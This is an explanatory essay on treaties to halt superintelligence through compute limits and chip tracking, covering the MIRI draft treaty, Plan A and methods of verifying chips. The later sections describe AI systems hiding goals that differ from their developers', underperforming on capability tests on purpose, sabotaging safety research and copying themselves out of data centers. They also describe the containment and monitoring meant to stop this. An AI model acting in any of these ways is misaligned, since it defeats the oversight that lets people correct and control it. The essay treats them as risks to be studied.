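# Preventing uncontrolled superintelligence by treaty and compute verification

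## The proposal and the problem it addresses

Superintelligence is AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, and several leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Some researchers want states to stop or delay its development by treaty. The parties would limit how much computation anyone may use to build a new AI system, and verify the limits by tracking the specialized chips that do the computing. The proposal follows the example of arms control, in particular the inspections used to check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons.

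Two groups have developed the idea in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, followed in July 2026 with Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

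### The argument for a supreme authority

Suppose engineers learn to build a superintelligence that obeys its operators. Somebody else may still build an uncontrolled system, meaning a superintelligence that no human institution can direct, correct or shut down. Some people conclude that only a world authority could keep humans in control for good. The argument runs as follows:

1. An obedient superintelligence keeps people safe only as long as nobody builds an uncontrolled one.
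2. One uncontrolled system, anywhere in the world, might be enough to cause a catastrophe.
3. Prevention must therefore cover the whole world and last forever.
4. Only a single supreme authority could ensure prevention of that kind.
5. So humans can keep superintelligence under control permanently only if such an authority exists.

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) called a world with such an authority a "singleton", which he defined as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. One reason he gave for wanting a singleton was that it could stop dangerous arms races, which a world of many independent powers may be unable to do.

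Seth Herd's essay *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* (2024) argues that obedient AI systems would not be safe enough by themselves. It starts from the optimistic assumption that the first very capable AIs will follow instructions. As more people come to hold systems that can improve themselves, Herd expects that someone will eventually order theirs to hide, build its own factories, grow more capable and take over. He thinks whoever strikes first will probably win. He likens this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others although all would do better by cooperating, except that here the game is played only once and the number of players keeps growing. The rogue system would obey one person, at least at first, but that would not protect everyone else. Herd thinks the world could survive a handful of superintelligences in the hands of a few governments,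 though not indefinitely.

The premise that one system might be enough is more open to dispute. Some of Herd's readers doubted that attack has so large an advantage over defense. One thought biotechnology came closest to being that lopsided and saw no reason to assume the same of other fields. Another objected that if the first attacker wins so easily, the first responsible group to build such a system could just as easily shut down all its rivals, and the dangerous spread of systems would never happen. Someone replied that shutting down rivals might succeed but still be difficult and bloody, so the people in charge might keep putting it off.

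Obedient systems might also serve as guards against uncontrolled ones. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that the people and companies operating these guards must obey the law, which may forbid what it takes to stop an uncontrolled system. These points don't settle how much damage a single system could do. But the argument needs only a serious chance of catastrophe, and the objections don't bring that chance near zero.

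The case for worldwide coverage is easier to make. Scher and his co-authors estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined a biological weapon that could kill billions in a single use, and argued that it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means of preventing that use. He also explained why prevention might have to last forever. Once a destructive technology is known, the danger ends only if people find an affordable defense or lose the ability to build the technology. Over time, small risks add up. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody builds an uncontrolled system, the chance of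 getting through a century without one is about 37 percent.

The remaining step is from worldwide, permanent prevention to a supreme authority. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists a singleton, meaning a single supreme authority, among the few arrangements that could in theory end competitive AI development, but warns of permanent power consolidation and totalitarian control. The first team with a safe and powerful AI could create a singleton by shutting down every other project by force, which AI safety writers call a "pivotal act". In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Andrew Critch says he thinks the arguments for that plan are flawed and that believing in it harms an institution.

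Supporters of a treaty agree that one uncontrolled system could be a disaster and that prevention has to reach every country, but they deny that this requires a world government. They think separate governments could prevent it by monitoring one another. The history of nuclear weapons gives this view some support. Bostrom notes that no one has used an atomic bomb in war since 1945 and that only nine states have such weapons, and he partly credits treaties and nonproliferation efforts. This was achieved without a world government. However, nine states still acquired the weapons, and if one uncontrolled superintelligence could be a disaster, the number built has to stay very close to zero.

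The treaty's supporters also relax the demand that prevention last forever. Scher and his co-authors want a halt that ends when safe development becomes possible, and Plan A has a target year. Whether this resolves the difficulty depends on conditions when the halt ends.

### Compute, and why verifiers watch chips

Governments can check each other's compliance with a treaty only if they have something to monitor. Under this proposal, they would monitor compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI. Most of it comes from specialized chips in data centers.

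An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, computers process enormous amounts of data and gradually adjust the parameters until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. A treaty can set different rules for training and inference, so that people can keep using the AI they already have while nobody trains anything much more capable.

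The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, it uses. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), and about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025.

FLOP measure the work in a training run, whereas FLOP per second measure how fast a chip can do it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, points out that a treaty could set its threshold in either unit. Because chips differ in speed, the MIRI draft counts them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. It says that 16 H100s cost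 very roughly $500,000 in 2025 and would form a cluster like that of a well-funded university lab.

At full speed, an H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one chip more than 30 years, 16 chips about two years, and 10,000 chips little more than a day. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Since a small cluster can complete a large run given enough time, verifiers have to consider how long chips run as well as how many there are.

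Chips matter to a treaty for the same reason uranium does. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Neither secrecy nor confiscating the ingredients would have worked. Actual bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, so inspectors can track them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly describes compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that a government can find it, deny it to people and count it. The supply also depends on a few companies. According to MIRI, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and only ASML in the Netherlands supplies the machines TSMC uses to do so.

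Algorithms have none of these properties. Once a researcher has published an algorithm, anyone can copy it for free or carry it across a border in their head. Keeping algorithms and data secure is possible to some degree, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats this as separate from the export controls and other measures that governments apply to chips. Verifiers could also, in principle, try to account for all the electricity that large-scale AI consumes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concluded that accounting for compute would be less intrusive than accounting for either electricity or algorithms.

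Verifiers can rule out forbidden projects by elimination, without searching every building on Earth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that if governments can account for nearly all AI chips and confirm that those chips are being used for something else, they can be confident that no dangerous project is going on in secret. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing Luisa Rodriguez's podcast interview with Plan A co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, put the share of AI compute in large data centers that states could declare at about 99 percent.

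The inference holds only while the uncounted chips are too few to build anything dangerous and AI still needs this sort of chip. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one critic predicted that researchers would find a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If that happened, counting 99 percent of the chips would no longer be enough to rule out a dangerous project.

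### The four working parts

A regime built on compute would have limits, chip tracking, checks on use, and enforcement. The limits prohibit activities such as training a model with more than an agreed number of FLOP; the MIRI draft also forbids some kinds of research. To track chips, the parties locate existing ones, follow new ones from the factory, and gather all but the smallest clusters in declared facilities. Checks on use establish what those chips are doing, because a data center training a forbidden model may look the same from the outside as one serving customers. Enforcement applies both to parties that cheat and to countries that never joined. It begins with inquiries and extra inspections and escalates to sanctions. As a last resort, the MIRI draft allows cyber or military strikes on a facility where someone is developing superintelligence.

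### Three separate questions

Scher and his co-authors think their version of such a regime would be technically sufficient to prevent uncontrolled systems if states put it in place today. They add that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will is missing. The engineering is also unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the main policy proposals for controlling chips assume the controls are feasible without demonstrating it. Success therefore depends heavily on how many chips a state could hide, what inspectors could learn inside a data center, and whether the other parties could act before a violator finished building such a system.

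A regime might prevent uncontrolled superintelligence for ten years and still fail in the thirtieth. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) is enthusiastic about the plan but expects it to last a few decades at most. Arms control agreements tend to break down, a hidden project would make more progress every year, and better chips and algorithms would eventually make dangerous training possible for a university. Plan A would use the time to learn how to make superintelligence safe. But if the treaty is then replaced by obedient superintelligences in several countries, the first premise of the argument applies again, and something other than the treaty has to keep everyone from building an uncontrolled one.

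The proposals are meant to keep power divided rather than create a singleton. As Rodriguez and Cox summarize Kokotajlo's case, Plan A would have no single global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and all of them could verify what the others were doing. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) likewise classifies a world restrained by treaties as multipolar, meaning that several independent powers remain, though it doesn't rule out that a singleton could still emerge. But Bostrom's concept of a singleton is broader than world government and can include a great variety of independent agents. A coalition that could find every chip, stop any violator and keep any member from leaving might therefore qualify.

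Requiring the treaty to be permanent makes it harder to avoid creating a singleton, or supreme authority. Wider inspections and harsher enforcement would help the regime last, but they would also bring it closer to being one. Bostrom's main worry about singletons is that if one goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it, since no outside society is left to compete with it, intervene or take in the people who flee. If the treaty could work only by becoming a singleton, its supporters would still arrive at the argument's conclusion, though by a more consensual route.

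## What the parties would agree to limit

The central rule of a treaty on superintelligence could take at least three forms. The parties could ban training AI beyond a fixed size, agree on a schedule for how fast AI may improve, or let one supervised project build superintelligence and forbid everyone else to try. To verify a ban, verifiers have to measure how much computation a training run uses. A schedule also requires them to judge how capable the resulting AI is, and a supervised project also requires them to judge whether people can control it, both of which are harder to measure than computation.

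### A ban on large training runs

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. It sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which normally means the further training a model gets after its first and largest run. The draft also counts any new training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many are free to download. Scher and colleagues think a treaty couldn't stop people from using these models but could stop them from making large changes to them.

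The draft also requires any cluster of chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s to be in a facility that the state has declared to the verifiers. Chips form a cluster if they are in one place, share a fast connection or work on the same job, so an owner couldn't escape the rule by splitting them between two buildings and linking them.

The cluster limit is there to make illegal training slow. At 8-bit precision, a number format that gives up some accuracy for speed, an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 50 percent utilization each one manages about 10¹⁵. Sixteen chips then do 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Dividing 10²² by that number gives about 625,000 seconds, or roughly a week. The other times follow in the same way:

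| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | More than ten weeks |

Somebody with 16 undeclared H100s could therefore exceed the approval threshold in a week, and counting chips wouldn't reveal it. They could break the post-training limit in less than three months. The main prohibition is the only limit they couldn't realistically break. Scher and colleagues accept this because they expect models below 10²⁴ FLOP to be harmless, at least with the algorithms of 2025. They chose 10²² for the lower threshold partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident.

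To get approval for a training run, the developer has to submit the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before the run starts, and they check that it uses only techniques on an approved list. The technical staff can ask for copies of the unfinished model and halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities. They can also exempt work they consider safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

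A numerical limit avoids some arguments about intentions. Under the draft, unauthorized training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The United States and the Soviet Union used a similar limit in 1974, when they agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A cap like that is easier to discuss productively than a promise not to develop excessively destructive warheads.

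### Compute as a proxy for capability

The obvious objection is that FLOP measure the computation used to train a model, while the danger comes from what the model can do. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in ability if one had better algorithms or data. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, which gives it abilities that its own training computation wouldn't suggest. Some models also solve harder problems when they use more computation during inference, which a limit on training doesn't cover. Scher and colleagues mention this last development, which began with OpenAI's o-series models, as an early sign that their approach could become less reliable.

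A compute limit will sometimes forbid a large model that is harmless, but exemptions can deal with those cases. The more serious problem is that it will sometimes allow a small model that is dangerous.

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability directly, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. Under a rule against dangerous abilities, inspectors would often identify a violation only once the dangerous model existed. With a compute limit, a developer can estimate the FLOP of a training run in advance, and an inspector can stop the run partway. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that frontier AI needs large amounts of computing power and will probably need more. If that is right, a limit on compute will at least catch the most ambitious projects.

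If nobody can predict what a training run will produce, that is a good reason to limit something other than capability, but it doesn't show that 10²⁴ FLOP is the right limit. It also means nobody can be certain that a run just below the limit is safe. Scher and colleagues accept this and set the limit low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the MIRI draft would allow. Developers had already exceeded the limit many times without a catastrophe. That experience is better evidence than a forecast, though it applies only to the methods developers were using at the time. As methods improve, the same 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a more capable model, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods, and the draft provides for both.

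Compute is thus a reasonable proxy if the parties want to stay well below the dangerous level, but much less useful if they want to approach it slowly and stop just before it.

### A scheduled slowdown

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country then declares its compute and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. Companies resume training in the early 2030s, in monitored data centers and under a ceiling on capability. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, and everyone in the world can use the resulting AIs.

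In the scenario, the ceiling on AI capability stops rising in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts. Companies may run more and more copies of these AIs but may not build smarter ones. Researchers use the pause and these AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Development resumes in 2040, but Rodriguez and Cox report that the pause could continue indefinitely if the safety problem remained unsolved.

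Plan A would also require companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models and what they are doing in their research clusters, though customers' conversations would stay private. In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo says this would let outsiders see whether a company was doing something unsafe, let the public find out what values developers were putting into their AIs, and let companies and countries that had fallen behind catch up, so that nobody had a monopoly.

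*Total research transparency would be nice* points out that full transparency would require governments to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. It predicts a more limited arrangement in which independent auditors inspect the research. Open publication would also help anyone running a secret project. Plan A reduces that risk by getting most of its progress from additional chips and holding back improvements in algorithms. However, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* cites a criticism by the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn them to building superintelligence if the agreement collapsed. The essay suggests a version of the plan that mainly limits compute, which would leave fewer chips available for this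 and be easier to enforce.

A compute limit would be easier to enforce than a ceiling on capability, which is hard to check. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers produce AIs "above a specified capability level". Somebody has to specify that level, devise tests for it and get rival governments to accept the results. Under the MIRI draft, an unauthorized run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is a violation, which leaves little to dispute. Under Plan A, two governments might look at the same test scores and disagree about whether an AI was as good as a top expert or already better. The model might also improve sharply between tests, or perform badly on purpose. Total transparency would help more with disagreements over scores and sudden improvements than with deliberate underperformance.

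The AI Futures Project's researchers would accept rules other than the slowdown. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable. He cited AI's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and said he believed AI could be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, answered that governments should pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate either Plan A or a longer halt like MIRI's. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown by the United States alone wouldn't be enough. The argument for a treaty rather than national regulation depends heavily on that estimate.

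### A permit for supervised superintelligence

The remaining option is to let a supervised project build superintelligence and prohibit all others. Scher and colleagues list a joint global project among the alternatives to their ban but reject it for now. They say that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to give advanced AI human values.

Yet their own ban might end with something similar, since they suggest that the parties could lift the restrictions once, among other conditions, a globally monitored project was proceeding with due caution. Plan A also ends with permission to build superintelligence. Unless the parties intend to stop forever, they will eventually have to decide who may build it and on what evidence.

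*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a project run by the US government alone. It recommends that the project continually assess whether it is on course to control systems more intelligent than humans, and remain able to turn away from rapid development if the evidence suggests it is not. Under an international permit, the other parties would need to check these judgments independently. They would also have to keep monitoring chips outside the permitted project, because the permit would achieve little if someone without one could build superintelligence first.

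Checking whether people can control a superintelligence is far harder than counting the operations used to train it. Kokotajlo warns of failures that become obvious only when it is too late. An AI that understands its situation might recognize that its goals differ from its developers' and hide this until it no longer needs to. Inspectors could then learn very little from its good behavior in tests. Errors would also matter more. Misjudging the size of a training run by a factor of two would probably do little harm if the limit includes a wide margin, but wrongly approving a superintelligence might be impossible to undo.

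Scher and colleagues also propose looking at the whole field of research. They would want to see several years of researchers repeatedly solving problems of this kind, and expert agreement that the methods work. That would be more convincing than one system's test results, but nobody could establish in advance whether methods that worked on weaker AIs would work on a much stronger one.

### Extending the limits to inference

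The MIRI draft mostly does not restrict inference, which makes sense only while existing AI is safe to run. Scher and colleagues warn that if merely running a trained model could cause a catastrophe, the treaty would have to control inference too. They say the same about AI that can automate much of AI research, because it could discover better algorithms that offset the hardware restrictions. They wanted the halt to come before anyone built such a system.

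There may be little time left for that. Scher and colleagues reported in 2025 that some major technology companies said AI was writing a substantial fraction of their code. They also cited independent experts whose median forecasts for AI automating AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Kokotajlo's median estimate is full automation by the end of 2028. Writing code is only part of research, so the companies' statements don't show that AI has reached the point the draft warns about, but that point comes before automation is complete. If the earlier forecasts are right, a treaty that took a year or two to negotiate would probably need rules on inference from its first day.

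Under such rules, verifiers would have to observe what a model is working on, because answering a customer's question and designing a better training algorithm are both inference. The temporary halt at the beginning of Plan A would probably rely on checks that chips are doing only inference. Those checks could confirm that nobody was training a model, but they wouldn't show whether thousands of copies of an existing model were doing AI research.

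Rodriguez and Cox suggest that governments, in the meantime, require companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and at most 20 percent for research and development. Enforcing this would require checking who the customers are, since a company could set up a client to do research on its behalf. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that checking only a model's training FLOP, or the share of compute that goes to training, probably won't be sufficient.

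Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on inference would be more invasive. The controls would also miss downloadable models run on clusters too small for the treaty to cover, and those models will keep getting more useful as users find better ways to run them. Small clusters can't run many copies at once, which limits how much research the models could do. Still, a treaty would have more control over the newest models, which companies keep on their own servers, than over models the public can already download.

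### Losing control inside a permitted facility

None of these limits stops an AI from escaping its operators' control inside a data center that follows the rules. A developer could declare every chip, keep it where inspectors expect it, and stay below every threshold, and the model could still do something nobody had authorized. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes how this could happen when AI agents do much of the development work. The agents might sabotage safety research, or plant malicious software in the developer's systems and use it to run copies of themselves on the developer's servers.

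Some loss of control has already happened in the real world. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* presents a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as a demonstration of it. This is the full version of Rodriguez's July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo. Rodriguez asked why OpenAI couldn't learn from the incident and keep fixing such problems as they appeared. Kokotajlo answered that developers can't test for every catastrophic fault, and that the necessary repairs would together delay them by much more than a few months.

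Counting chips or FLOP wouldn't reveal a failure of this kind. If the parties want protection against it, the treaty has to set security standards for declared facilities and let inspectors check that the facilities meet them.

Plan A depends heavily on such standards, because it allows very large numbers of expert-level AIs to work for years before anyone is sure they can be trusted. Astral Codex Ten describes data centers with connections so slow that copying a model out over the network would take decades. Guards would search everyone entering or leaving for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch what the models did and report anything suspicious to human monitors.

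The limit on connections would have to be strict. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. For copying the model out of the facility to take 20 years, the facility could send only about 13,000 bits a second, which is slower than a late-1990s dial-up modem. That is roughly 1,600 characters of text a second, enough for perhaps a dozen chatbot conversations at once. With a model a hundred times larger, the facility could send a hundred times as much, still far too little for a commercial service. Facilities that serve the public would therefore need other protections, such as filters on what leaves the building, and an intelligent system might find ways around those.

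The importance of containment also depends on which AIs the parties allow. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would keep new models relatively weak, so containment would matter less, although the stronger models that already exist would still need it. Under the slowdown, containment is the main safeguard for about a decade, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A. Astral Codex Ten concedes that none of the plan's containment measures would work on a superintelligence, so the parties would have to be confident that such a system was safe before they let anyone switch it on.

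## Tracking chips and finding undeclared data centers

Verifiers can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the chips are. New chips are fairly easy to follow, because a handful of factories make nearly all of them. The millions of chips companies have already bought are harder to trace, and a government that wanted to cheat could hide some of them.

### From the factory to a declared data center

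AI chips depend on ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, and on TSMC's factories, which make around 90 percent of the advanced processors. They also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory, and a packaging plant joins it and the processor into one unit. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, no other company can match TSMC's scale in packaging either.

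Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow chips through the fabrication of processors and memory, testing, packaging and assembly into servers. They would then track each sale and delivery until someone installed the chips in a declared data center. The draft leaves the exact records to an annex, but inspectors could presumably compare the counts at one step with those at the next. If a packaging plant received parts for 100,000 chips and shipped 95,000, it would have to account for the other 5,000. Inspectors could also tell AI chips from phone chips, because AI chips have much more high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices.

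The parties would control chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a factory can keep making new ones. A country might also join the treaty, build up its chip industry and then leave. Every member of the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body, would therefore have to approve any transfer of equipment between parties. The council would begin with just the United States and China. Parties could normally sell chips to each other once the treaty's technical staff had recorded the sale, but they normally couldn't sell chips to countries outside the treaty. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

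Each country would also keep a register of its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the chips' location, type, number and any serial numbers, and how they are connected. Before chips moved, the country would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had overseen its destruction and the technical staff had received a certificate. Otherwise an owner could report chips as scrap, repair them and use them somewhere else.

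*How to Catch a GPU* considers this part of the regime workable, since nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today and the parties could halt production if tracking failed. The main complication is China's emerging chip industry. The *AI Chip Owners* database, from the research group Epoch AI, counts Chinese-made chips such as Huawei's Ascend together with those that Chinese companies imported legally. The combined figure was about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or 5 to 6 percent of the world total, so Chinese factories had made less than that. The United States and its allies could cut off the supply of TSMC chips, but they have less power over chips that China makes itself. Tracking those would require China to let inspectors into its factories.

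### Chips already sold

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. In October 2026, it reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the cumulative total sold grew at the same rate, it would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

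Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2025. But it had located only 15 percent of the world's AI chips using permits, company documents and satellite images, though it looked only for large facilities. Governments could do much better, because they can require owners to report where their chips are. Kokotajlo estimates that states could declare about 99 percent of AI compute, assuming they use that power.

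Even the owners of some chips are unknown. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to major companies. (The paper calls them chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count of H100-equivalents.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese companies and 3.4 million to smaller firms and unknown buyers. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

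Chips are hard to track because they change hands so often. Tavenner (2026) explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. The chip designer's records may end with the first sale. Existing chips also lack software that reports their location, and an owner who wants to hide them could refuse to install it.

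The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press reports about smuggled or missing chips. Because much smuggling goes undetected, it estimates that the true total through 2025 was between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's compute, and slightly more than the 615,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

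Chips that smugglers hid from American officials aren't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government. Many are probably in ordinary commercial use, and if China joined a treaty, it could find their owners or pay them to come forward. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy the chips, or let owners keep them in a monitored facility and use them remotely. The smuggling figures are therefore better evidence of how easily chips escape tracking than of how many China would conceal after signing a treaty.

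The MIRI draft gives each country 120 days to find all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and submit its first register. Large data centers could stay where they are. Under a more detailed timetable in an appendix, authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100, but would need two years to find the rest. By this timetable, the 120-day deadline is too short for the smallest clusters the draft covers. Scher and colleagues mention staged deadlines as an alternative, but warn that these would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

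Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth finding even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share of the total. Old chips wear out, so the problem should shrink with time if no new chips escape monitoring. The early years would be the riskiest, because a country could enter the treaty with a secret stock of working chips.

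### Checking locations by signal timing

Governments could also have chips report where they are. Satellite navigation would give a precise position, but a smuggler could fake the signal. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, instead recommends measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message.

A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another device can't answer for it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is probably no more than 200 kilometers away, and even at the full speed of light it couldn't be more than 300. If a company declared a chip in Singapore but smuggled it to Shanghai, 3,800 kilometers away, a server in Singapore would wait at least 38 milliseconds for a reply through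 fiber. The smuggler could slow the reply down, which would make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't speed it up enough to make it seem closer.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways of locating chips, including signal timing, physical inspections, chips sent in by mail, video inspections and inventory software. Only timing and physical inspections met their standards for accuracy, security, repeatability and verifiability. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. CSET recommends using timing for routine checks, along with a small number of inspections.

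Signal timing works only when a chip is switched on and connected. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that it gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A secret government data center could evade it by staying offline. If the missing chips were registered, their failure to respond would be a clue, but nobody would expect a response from unregistered chips. Scher and colleagues also doubt that the security features of current chips would withstand a determined state. The method is therefore much better suited to catching smugglers and private companies than to exposing a government project.

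The United States may soon require location checks on exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026. A week earlier, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer had been indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) linked the bill's new urgency to that indictment. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reported that in mid-November Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defense act and expected to release a final text in December.

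The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of verifying whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose signal timing or periodic audits. Rehman objects that the audits could be announced in advance, which might give an owner time to move chips before the auditors arrived. The bill also covers only chips in foreign countries. China would want the same assurance about chips inside the United States, so a treaty would have to cover those too.

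In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relayed the interview, also reports that Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. The tool lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in, but Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Because the tool is voluntary and controlled by the customer, it does little to stop a customer who is cheating.

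### Finding hidden sites

Verifiers can search for undeclared chips by looking for the buildings that hold them. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. A site with hundreds of thousands of H100s uses as much power as a small city, so it needs substations, transmission lines and large cooling equipment, all of which satellites can photograph. The owner could bury the transmission lines, but Scher and colleagues note that the digging would take a long time and be visible. They also suggest inspecting aluminum smelters and desalination plants, because a data center's power use wouldn't stand out there.

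*How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 paper by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, estimates how small a facility could get before each of the measures in eight earlier proposals stopped working. It concludes that, as facilities get smaller, the search for hidden sites would fail before either the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of declared ones, although most of the proposals focus more on declared chips.

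Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a tower on a 2,000-square-meter building would stand out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

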